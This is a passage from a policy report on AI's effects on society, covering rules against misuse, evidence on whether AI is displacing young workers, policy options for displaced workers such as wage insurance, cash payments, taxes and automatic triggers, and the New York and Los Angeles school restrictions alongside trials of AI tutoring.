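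Governments can also put duties on businesses, which are easier to find than criminals. British banks have to refund scam victims even if the police don't catch the scammer, and a DNA supplier can be required to refuse an order before anyone has committed a crime. Neither duty requires the government to control what AI researchers study or publish.

These replies work well for fraud and fairly well for hacking. They are much weaker for an engineered pathogen, because a single success could kill millions and DNA screening still has large gaps. A narrow restriction on releasing models with expert virology skills therefore seems justified, even though it would apply before any attack and burden innocent developers. It should at least avoid the third mark. A legislature could define the capability, let vetted scientists keep working with it, and let developers challenge a decision in court. Narayanan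 and Kapoor ask supporters of such powers to specify where they would stop. An expiry date would help, since lawmakers would have to justify the restriction again or let it lapse.

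## Is AI displacing workers?

Rules against misuse can't help the hospital's records clerks, who lost their jobs without anyone breaking a rule. By late 2026 there was no sign of widespread job loss from AI in the United States, or in Denmark, where the data are unusually good. But American employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can do, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

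### Why exposure is not the same as job loss

Most jobs consist of many tasks, and a new technology usually automates only some of them. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, a model of the US economy in 2030, divides a nurse's tasks into those AI leaves unchanged, those it helps with, those it automates and new ones it creates. Employment can rise or fall depending on the combined effect of these changes.

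Suppose ten hospital clerks handle 1,000 records requests a week, and AI halves the work each request takes. If the number of requests stays the same, the hospital needs only five clerks. If lower prices lead insurers and researchers to send 2,000 a week, it still needs ten people, or twelve if checking the AI's output takes two more. Requests for hospital records probably won't double, so these clerks have reason to worry. Demand for software has more room to grow, because many businesses want programs they can't afford. Even where total employment holds up, the hospital may not give the new checking jobs to its existing clerks.

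### How researchers measure exposure

Occupational exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. Researchers usually start from a database that lists the tasks in about 800 US occupations. Eloundou and colleagues (2023) scored each task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do that, and 0 otherwise. A clerk who spends half her time on tasks scored 1, 30% on tasks scored 0.5 and the rest on tasks scored 0 has an exposure of 0.65.

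Anthropic combines these scores with data on how people use Claude. It counts a task only if a language model could speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. Authorising a prescription refill, for example, gets the top theoretical score, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. Use that assists a person counts half as much as automated use. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but Claude covered only 33%.

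Both figures are probably too low for late 2026. The theoretical scores reflect what models could do in early 2023, and the usage data leave out every rival product. A high score also doesn't show whether AI will replace a worker or make her more valuable. An earlier attempt to identify the US jobs most at risk of moving abroad picked out about a quarter of all US jobs, and a decade later employment in most of those had grown healthily.

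### What a 13% gap can mean

To look for effects on employment, researchers compare jobs with high and low exposure. In this invented example, each group starts at 100.

| Workers | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Exposed jobs relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 94 | 108 | 13% lower |
| Older | 104 | 106 | 2% lower |

Employment fell by 6% in the exposed jobs and grew by 8% elsewhere. The 13% is the gap between the two (94 / 108 = 0.87), so it doesn't mean that 13% of young workers lost their jobs. The comparison may also count some people twice. If six young people become care workers instead of programmers, one group loses six workers and the other gains six, though nobody is out of work.

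Many things besides AI could produce the gap. Higher interest rates hit technology companies hard, some of which had hired too many people during the pandemic. Remote work makes some office jobs easier to move abroad. An ageing population needs more home carers, which raises the figure for the other jobs.

Comparing young workers with older ones removes the effects of anything that affects a whole occupation equally, and reduces the gap in the example to about 11%. It doesn't remove the effect of an ordinary hiring freeze, which hurts newcomers most.

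### Young workers on US payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, follows workers aged 22 to 25 from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026. Employment in this age group fell about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the rest. Relative to the rest, employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell 19% (0.89/1.10), up from 15% in the data to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

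Several findings are consistent with an effect of AI. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. The gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology companies and computer occupations.

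Other results fit AI displacement less well. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, began to open before generative AI was widely used, and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, so other causes probably explain the earlier part of the decline.

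Similar gaps have appeared without AI. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) applied the same exposure scores to US government data from earlier downturns. Comparing young workers with older ones, they found a gap of about 16% recently, about 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around the 2008–09 recession. But older workers in exposed jobs also lost ground around those recessions, and they seem not to have done so recently. The recent gap is also unusually large for a period without a downturn. In data from a second government source, the recent gap was 12% or 2%, depending on the calculation.

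Another reason for doubt is that advertisements for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, according to a finding by Iscenko and Millet cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). AI probably accounts for some of the 19%, but the evidence doesn't support blaming it for the whole gap.

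### Employers that adopt AI

If AI is the cause, the employers that use it should be the ones hiring fewer people. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could test this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* because Denmark lets researchers link surveys to official records of pay and hours. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. They compared chatbot users with similar workers who didn't use them, before and after chatbots arrived.

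By December 2024, chatbots' average effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't. But where employers encouraged it, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the AI's output. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other work.

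This is strong evidence against the idea that companies stop recruiting once they buy a chatbot. It doesn't rule out that companies without chatbots lost business to those that had them, or stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve. The data also end before agents could reliably do long pieces of work. In the United States, however, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found slower junior hiring at companies that adopted AI. They identified those companies by their job advertisements, and Humlum and Vestergaard question how well such advertisements show who uses the tools.

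### Unemployment and hiring in late 2026

National figures show little sign that AI is displacing workers. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But hiring was weak. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 90,000.

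The Yale Budget Lab tracks the mix of occupations, and its researchers wrote for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the jobs most at risk. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

These results are compatible with a 19% gap among young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of ADP's sample in 2022, and about two-thirds of all workers in the sample were in the more exposed occupations. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, the gap amounts to about 1% of all jobs. A change that small could easily be missed in a national total, especially if many of the people affected found other work.

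Unemployment figures by occupation can also miss people who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation to report. Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, using a method that could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It did find that workers aged 22 to 25 were starting new jobs in those occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant.

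*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) avoided this problem by counting graduates regardless of occupation. Their unemployment rate did not jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase over earlier summers. The New York Fed's unemployment rate for recent graduates was 5.6% in the second quarter, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026).

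### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 75,321 cuts for November, the highest total for that month since 2022. The total for the year so far was 692,510, down 41% from the same period in 2025. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts and 142,393, or 21%, of the year's cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

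Employers attributed more than 16 times as many announced job cuts to AI in November as in October, an increase too large to be explained by a month's improvement in AI. One announcement probably explains much of it. Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, said it would cut 20–30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030, and Ohio's announced cuts were 15,790, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. Many of the cuts announced in November may therefore be plans for the next four years. Still, Andy Challenger points out in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that the employers citing AI now include insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies.

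Employers' explanations for job cuts are weak evidence of the cause. A company can look efficient by blaming AI instead of citing poor sales, which would make it look badly run. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of angering customers. A law requiring employers to report AI layoffs would have the same problem. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast say a plan must name the work that AI changes. This test is sensible because an outsider could later check whether AI was doing that work.

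Even if every claim were true, the total would be only about 13,000 cuts a month, in a country where employers typically lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. But the count leaves out jobs that employers never fill. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring, much as the payroll data suggest.

### Will agents shorten the delay?

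Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ widely. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Unemployment of 4.0% doesn't yet refute Amodei's prediction, which runs to 2030.

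The argument for slow change is that reorganising work around a tool takes longer than buying it. A hospital that buys AI software has to connect it to its records, satisfy regulators, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, and the Danish results fit their view so far. The companies Anthropic interviewed also said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces.

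The opposing argument is that agents require less reorganisation than chatbots. A worker has to learn how to fit a chatbot into her day, but an agent can use the software a company already has and take over a whole assignment. Agents can now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Output per person had risen, and junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Anthropic builds and sells these agents, so few employers will move as fast, but its experience shows that the delay isn't fixed.

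It also shows that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Suppose an agent writes in minutes a report that used to take a person eight hours. If she needs two hours to check it, she can deliver four reports a day instead of one. If checking takes six hours, her output rises by only a third, however fast the agent is. How quickly agents displace workers may therefore depend less on what agents can do than on how much of their work employers can trust without checking.

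The table lists figures that could help settle the dispute. The last two columns are rough predictions.

| Figure | Latest reading | If adoption is slow | If agents shorten the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computer and mathematical work covered by Claude | 33%, against 94% in theory | Rises a few points a year | Most of the gap closes within about three years |
| Time a person needs to check a day's worth of agent work | No national figure | Stays at several hours | Falls to minutes |
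| Ages affected in exposed occupations | Mainly 22–25, with faint signs up to 34 | Stays mostly among the young | Spreads to experienced workers |
| Extra unemployment in exposed occupations | Too small to detect | Stays below one percentage point | Rises well above one point |
| Hiring at employers that use AI, compared with others | No difference in Denmark up to 2024 | Little difference | Clearly lower at employers that use agents |

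A recession could also raise unemployment in exposed occupations, so the unemployment figure needs to be read alongside output per worker. If companies produce more while hiring less, AI is a more likely cause than weak demand. The last row would be the most informative because it separates employers that use AI from those that don't. Repeating the Danish study with data from 2026 would show whether AI agents have changed the result.

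## What can governments do for workers whom AI displaces?

A records clerk whose hospital has replaced her with AI needs money while she looks for work, and perhaps afterwards if her next job pays less. Governments have decades of experience with workers who lost jobs to recessions and imports, so there is good evidence on several ways to help her. But most of that evidence comes from times when displaced workers could usually find other jobs. A scheme that worked then could fail if AI permanently displaced large numbers of people.

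### Layoff notices and reports on AI

US law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The employer bears the cost, because it keeps paying workers while they look for other jobs. Cederlöf and colleagues (2025) found that Swedish workers entitled to longer notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs.

Some states now also ask whether AI caused the layoff. New York added a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation" to its layoff notice form in March 2025. More than 160 companies filed notices over the next year and none blamed AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Yet US employers publicly blamed AI for 54,694 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). Perhaps none of the New York layoffs involved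 AI, but it seems more likely that some companies left the box blank because they weren't sure the question was compulsory and had nothing to gain by ticking it.

California's new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), applies when an employer lays off at least 50 people within 30 days at a site with 75 or more workers. If AI or other automation was a substantial cause, the employer must list the jobs lost, the tasks it will automate and the type of AI. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. The rule is cheap. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026), officials expected an earlier version to cost $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year to run. But "substantial" is open to argument. For example, a hospital that lays off 60 clerks after buying AI software and losing a government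 grant could blame either one.

A bigger weakness is that layoff notices, like Challenger's count of job cuts, leave out jobs that employers never fill. California has only asked officials to report on hiring by 2028. New York's AI Labor Information Act would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on jobs they cut, created or left unfilled because of AI. The legislature passed it in 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). A company that doesn't report could be fined up to $500 a day, though Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* explains that the state could waive the fines if the company files within 90 days of a warning.

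The main federal proposal is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The reports would be quarterly, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026). A House version followed in June 2026. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The American Action Forum, a think tank, describes a milder bill under which companies could choose whether to report and officials could not hold a refusal against them, so the companies with the most to hide would presumably refuse.

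All these rules depend on employers explaining their own motives. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a more promising idea. At a Senate hearing in July, the economist Liya Palagashvili suggested adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file, and linking surveys of businesses to their actual hiring and pay. Researchers could then compare employers that use AI with those that don't, as the Danish study did, without relying on employers' explanations. Such data would be useful however many jobs AI displaced, but it wouldn't replace the clerk's lost income.

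### Does retraining work?

Members of Congress introduced six bills on AI and jobs in the year to March 2026, and GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* identifies data and training as the bills' two priorities.

Much of the evidence on retraining comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that paid for training and longer unemployment benefits for people who lost their jobs to imports. An official evaluation in 2012 compared participants with similar people on ordinary unemployment benefits. Participants were still earning less than the comparison group four years later, and the evaluators estimated a net cost to society of about $54,000 per participant.

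Hyman (2018) found a much more favourable result. Government investigators decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified for help, and some were more lenient than others. Cases reached them more or less at random, so whether similar workers got help depended on who handled their case. Workers who got help gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained. After ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than those who didn't get help, though by then they were no longer earning more per year.

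Hyman's comparison is more convincing than the earlier evaluation's. Participants in that evaluation often came from collapsing local industries, so the people they were compared with may have had better prospects from the start. Four years is also a short time to judge a course that can last two. But Hyman's study can't fully separate the value of the training from the value of the longer benefits.

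Training for a specific industry can do better. Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that prepare people for jobs in fields such as health care and information technology, and found that they raised earnings by 14–39% in the year after training. But these programmes usually select applicants with basic skills and motivation, so the gains might be smaller if they admitted everyone.

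Retraining would probably work much less well if displacement were large and lasting. Someone has to predict which jobs will survive, and a clerk who spends two years learning bookkeeping may find that AI can now do that work. If 100 retrained clerks compete for 60 vacancies, 40 will not get a job, however good the course was. GovAI also doubts that pilots, grants and employer tax credits could expand fast enough.

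Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers who lost jobs because of foreign trade, lapse in July 2022. A version for AI would need officials to decide which layoffs AI had caused. Employers in New York have left the automation checkbox on layoff notices empty, which suggests how hard that would be. It would be simpler to help people who lose a job "for any reason", as the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends.

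### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. Under the main US scheme, which was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the government paid workers aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages. Payments could last up to two years and total up to $10,000, and workers qualified only if their new job paid $50,000 a year or less.

Suppose the clerk is 52 and moves from a job paying $60,000 to one paying $40,000. Half the gap is $10,000 a year, so she reaches the cap after one year, although the rules would otherwise allow two. Her income is $50,000 in the first year and $40,000 in the second. The table shows what she would get at other salaries.

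| New salary | Half the gap, per year | How long payments last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55,000 | $2,500 | Not eligible | $0 |
| $50,000 | $5,000 | 2 years | $10,000 |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | 1 year | $10,000 |
| $30,000 | $15,000 | 8 months | $10,000 |

Because of the cap, support ends soonest for the people whose pay has fallen most. The cap is also small compared with what many of them lose. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that long-serving workers who left struggling companies in Pennsylvania were, several years later, still earning about 25% less than expected. If the clerk's pay stays $20,000 lower for ten years, the scheme replaces 5% of her loss.

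Even so, the scheme worked well. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers who were just old enough to qualify when they lost their jobs with workers who were slightly too young. Those who qualified were 8–17 percentage points more likely to be employed over the next two years and earned about $18,000 more over four years, mainly because they returned to work sooner. They therefore paid more tax and claimed less in benefits, so the scheme paid for itself even on cautious assumptions.

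Wage insurance might work less well on a much larger scale. When few people have it, one of them can take a vacancy quickly without much effect on everyone else. If the whole town is looking for work, that person may take a job a neighbour would otherwise have got. In a French trial of help for young jobseekers, Crépon and colleagues (2013) showed that those who got help found work faster, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce. Wage insurance also pays nothing to someone who can't find a job at all.

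It still seems the best of these tools as long as other jobs exist, and a new version could drop the age limit. If a million people a year each received the full $10,000, the gross cost would be $10 billion a year.

### What $1,000 a month did

Cash payments don't depend on finding work or finishing a course. OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund, ran one of the largest US trials. It gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. A comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month.

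Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that the larger payments reduced work slightly. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their employment rate was 2 percentage points lower. They earned about $1,500 a year less, so the $12,000 in payments still left them about $10,500 better off. Their partners also worked less. The money didn't lead to better jobs, which counts against the hope that cash lets people hold out for work that suits them.

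The effects on health were disappointing. Miller and colleagues (2024) found that stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but both effects were gone by the second. People used more medical care, yet their physical health didn't measurably improve, even on blood tests.

These results are good evidence of what a temporary payment does for a few people. They can't show what a national scheme would do, because 1,000 people spread over two states are too few to change rents, wages or taxes. If everyone in a city got $1,000 a month, landlords might raise rents. If many people cut their hours, employers might have to pay more. People might also make different decisions about work if the payments were permanent, or if their friends received them too. Giving each of the roughly 270 million American adults $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of all federal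 spending in 2025.

Alaska comes closer to a real test, because it has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found no effect on total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that residents spent the money locally, which created jobs. A small trial could not detect that effect. But the dividend is usually $1,000–2,000 a year, too little to live on.

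Cash payments would work better than training or wage insurance if there were too few jobs, because people don't need a job to receive them. But they would be hard to pay for. Income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of federal revenue and fall largely on wages, so the government would collect less just as more people needed help.

### Taxes on automation, computing and profits

One argument for taxing automation is that existing taxes favour it. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at 25.5–33.5% but equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. Suppose the clerk costs the hospital $50,000 a year, of which $10,000 is tax, and an AI system costs $45,000, of which $2,000 is tax. The hospital will choose the AI, even though the clerk would be cheaper without the taxes, at $40,000 against $43,000. A tax on automation or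 a lower tax on wages could correct this.

The main argument against taxing automation is that it discourages investments that make a country richer. Automation is also hard to define, since the same software may replace one clerk and help another. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) found a case for taxing robots only temporarily, while people whose skills the robots replace are still of working age. Such a tax makes sense as help for a clerk who chose her career before anyone expected it to be automated, but less sense for a teenager who can still choose a different one.

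A tax on computing is easier to assess, because most large-scale AI runs in a limited number of data centres. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a similar levy in May 2025, perhaps 3% of the revenue companies earn when people use their models. On $200 billion of revenue, that would raise $6 billion, enough to pay the full $10,000 of wage insurance to 600,000 people but only about $22 to each adult. Such taxes fall equally on a hospital that uses AI to replace its clerks and a laboratory that uses it to search for a new drug. Companies can also move data centres abroad, and a levy on sales would miss those that run an open-weight model on their own computers.

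Taxing profits discourages useful AI less than taxing automation does, especially if companies can deduct what they invest. It also avoids the need to define automation. But AI developers may not make most of the profit. If competition keeps the price of AI low, the gains from a hospital's use of AI, for example, will go to the hospital or its patients, so a tax aimed only at AI companies would miss them. A broader tax on company profits would reach some of these gains, though multinational companies are good at moving profits to low-tax countries.

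### Public ownership stakes

A government could instead own part of the AI industry and share the returns with the public. Alaska shares oil money with its residents, and in August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. The public's income from AI companies would rise if money shifted from wages to company profits, which is when displaced workers would need it. The government also would not have to work out which jobs AI had replaced.

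The risks depend on how the government gets the shares. If it borrows to buy them at the market price, the public gains only if the shares earn more than the interest on the debt, and loses if AI companies turn out to be overvalued. If it requires companies to hand them over, the requirement is effectively a tax and may discourage investment. Owning part of an AI company also creates a conflict of interest, because the government loses money when its own regulators delay a dangerous model.

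Income from public ownership of AI companies would be modest at first. Suppose the companies were worth $10 trillion and the public owned 10% of them. A fund that paid out 4% a year would distribute $40 billion, or about $150 a year per U.S. adult. Dividends large enough to live on would require a much larger stake or an enormous rise in the companies' value. Public ownership is therefore more useful as insurance against an extreme future than as help for someone who loses her job next year.

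### Who proposes what

| Proposer | Main ideas | Interest to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Training in most scenarios; adjustment aid and taxes on computing if disruption is worse; a national wealth fund if it is severe | Sells AI to employers, and would pay some of these taxes |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | A public wealth fund, more tax on capital, and benefits that expand automatically | A fund would give voters a stake in AI companies' growth |
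| Google, 2026 | Several bipartisan workforce bills | Sells AI, and promotes its own training courses |
| Unions | Notice, reporting and more say for workers over AI | Represent people who have jobs more than those not yet hired |
| Senator Mark Kelly, September 2026 | Training, paid work experience and a safety net, funded by the AI industry | Unions that could help to run the programmes back the bill |
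| Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats, October 2026 | Longer and broader unemployment benefits | Can promise voters more while federal taxpayers bear much of the cost |

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* presented ideas, many of them from outside economists, without endorsing them. Matching the response to the severity of the disruption is sensible, but publishing a list that commits the company to nothing is also an easy way to look responsible. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* was also a set of ideas for discussion. Google has gone further by endorsing bills. Since most of the early bills concern data and training, supporting them costs the company much less than a tax would.

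Unions have focused on legislation. California's union federation sponsored SB 951, and the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters lobbied for New York's reporting bill. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Senator Mark Kelly's office, lists endorsements of his proposal from the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers. Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would make the AI industry pay, while many other proposals don't specify who would. The fund would still face the problems with taxing AI companies, and the companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

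### Help that starts automatically

Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ too widely for a legislature to plan around one of them. Lawmakers can instead agree in advance that help will expand when unemployment or wages cross a set level, and shrink when they recover. Such a triggered measure costs little if AI displaces few people. It also works whatever caused the job losses, so nobody has to prove that AI was responsible.

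Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits, and people could receive them for 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%, according to Blake (2026) in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. An earlier bill, which Senator Michael Bennet's office (2025) summarised, would also have added weeks automatically.

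The longest benefits would start only if unemployment reached 8.5%. US unemployment is 4.0%, so about 7.7 million more people would have to be out of work. The gap in young people's employment described earlier amounts to about 1% of all jobs, so it would not trigger the longest benefits even if AI caused all of it and every one of those young people were unemployed. Many of them wouldn't qualify for ordinary unemployment insurance anyway, because it depends on past earnings. Wyden's bill includes a separate jobseeker allowance, which could help if it covers people looking for their first job.

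A lower unemployment threshold for aid brings help sooner but causes more false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Unemployment crossed that threshold in July 2024, but no recession followed. Larger measures should have higher thresholds, because a false alarm that adds four weeks of benefits is tolerable, but one that sends everyone a cheque is expensive.

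Triggers also have to work if displacement lasts. Under one existing rule for extended benefits, a state's unemployment rate must be at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than in the same months of one of the previous two years. If AI pushed a state's rate from 4% to 8% and kept it there, after two years the rate would no longer be higher than in either of the previous two years, and the extra benefits would stop even though just as many people were out of work. A trigger based only on the level of unemployment would keep the benefits in place.

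Unemployment figures miss people who give up looking for work or settle for much lower pay, so lawmakers may want to base triggers for aid on wages as well. But average wages can rise when people lose their jobs. Suppose a hospital employs five clerks at $30,000 and five programmers at $60,000. If it lays off all the clerks, the average wage rises from $45,000 to $60,000, while total wages fall from $450,000 to $300,000. Total wages are therefore a better guide, and states could calculate them by occupation if employers listed each worker's occupation in the records they already file.

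## What can be done about disruption to schools and personal relationships?

Unemployment benefits start when someone loses a job, but there is no such clear starting date for a student who lets a chatbot do her algebra homework or a lonely man who talks to one every night. They chose the product themselves, and no criminal or employer has harmed them. The product works as advertised and may help them, at least at first. Any harm builds up over months, and by then the habit may be hard to break. If enough people form such habits, this could contribute to the passive loss of control described earlier, but the habits are worth worrying about even if it doesn't.

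When harm develops slowly, governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench rules that don't work, but waiting can leave people unprotected. The dilemma is less severe in schools because researchers can randomly assign classes to use AI and then test what the students have learned.

### The restrictions in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest US school districts blocked ChatGPT soon after its release in late 2022 but softened their positions within months (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Both introduced new restrictions in September 2026.

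New York City announced a one-year pause on generative AI use by students through eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. The pause covers about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the city's students, according to *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026). High school students can still use AI for limited purposes, such as learning how it works, and the city exempts assistive technology for students with disabilities and those learning English. Teachers may use approved tools to plan lessons, but may not use AI to grade work or counsel students in crisis, according to Taitt's *No AI until high school*.

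The Los Angeles school district went further on age by restricting generative AI for all students. Software now blocks it on the laptops and tablets the district gives them, which surprised parents and the school board (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The restriction lasts for the 2026–27 school year while the district writes new guidelines (Sunil, 2026, *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students*).

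Neither the New York City nor the Los Angeles school district can control what students do at home on their own devices (Ross, 2026, *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean for the Future*). This is a serious gap, because homework is the schoolwork students can most easily have a chatbot do. It will also be hard to tell whether New York's pause changes anything. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that officials were disabling AI features in 38 programs but admitted they had little data on how much AI schools were using.

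### Explaining the work or doing it

Most research on AI in education can't show whether AI caused the results. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) found only 52 papers that could credibly test cause and effect in a collection of 1,686. Older summaries of the field are a poor substitute. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 of them, which found that they had serious flaws and that all of them reported positive results.

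In the 52 better studies, students generally learned more when AI explained material or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. About 1,000 Turkish high school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with unrestricted access did better in practice than those without it, but 17% worse in an exam where nobody could use it. A version limited to hints largely avoided this harm. Brazilian undergraduates who used ChatGPT to prepare a presentation took 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't, and scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

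School chatbots may sometimes help students more by giving them the answer. In another of the studies, US college students who immediately got the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints.

New York's exception for teachers also carries some risk. When researchers in Türkiye gave teachers an AI assistant for a semester, the teachers' students became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told them about the assistant. Exam scores didn't change on average, but they fell among students of weaker teachers. The teachers mostly used the AI to generate materials, which they barely revised.

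### Three tutoring trials

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 seem to contradict one another. They measure effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 48 mathematics classes | Students behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors |
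| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Use of AI | In pairs, during lessons planned by teachers | Optional help during daily online practice | Optional chatbot on the course website |
| Comparison | Standard lessons | Usual remedial teaching, including other software | The same or similar courses without the chatbot |
| Effect | +0.26 SD in test scores | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year in test scores | −0.37 SD in grades between sections of the same course |

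The Sierra Leone trial, reported in *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026), had the best result and by far the most use. Teachers set the goals and led a discussion after students worked with Google's Gemini, which 69% of students used for at least the 12 hours requested. Google helped run the trial of its own product, although an outside company wrote the tests. The effect plausibly lies between 0.03 and 0.49 SD, so it could be tiny or very large. The trial also can't separate Gemini's effect from that of the devices, the pair work and the more structured lessons. Google equates the gain to 1.2–1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries, but this figure is large partly because students there usually gain only about 0.15–0.22 SD a year. Students who were already good at mathematics benefited most.

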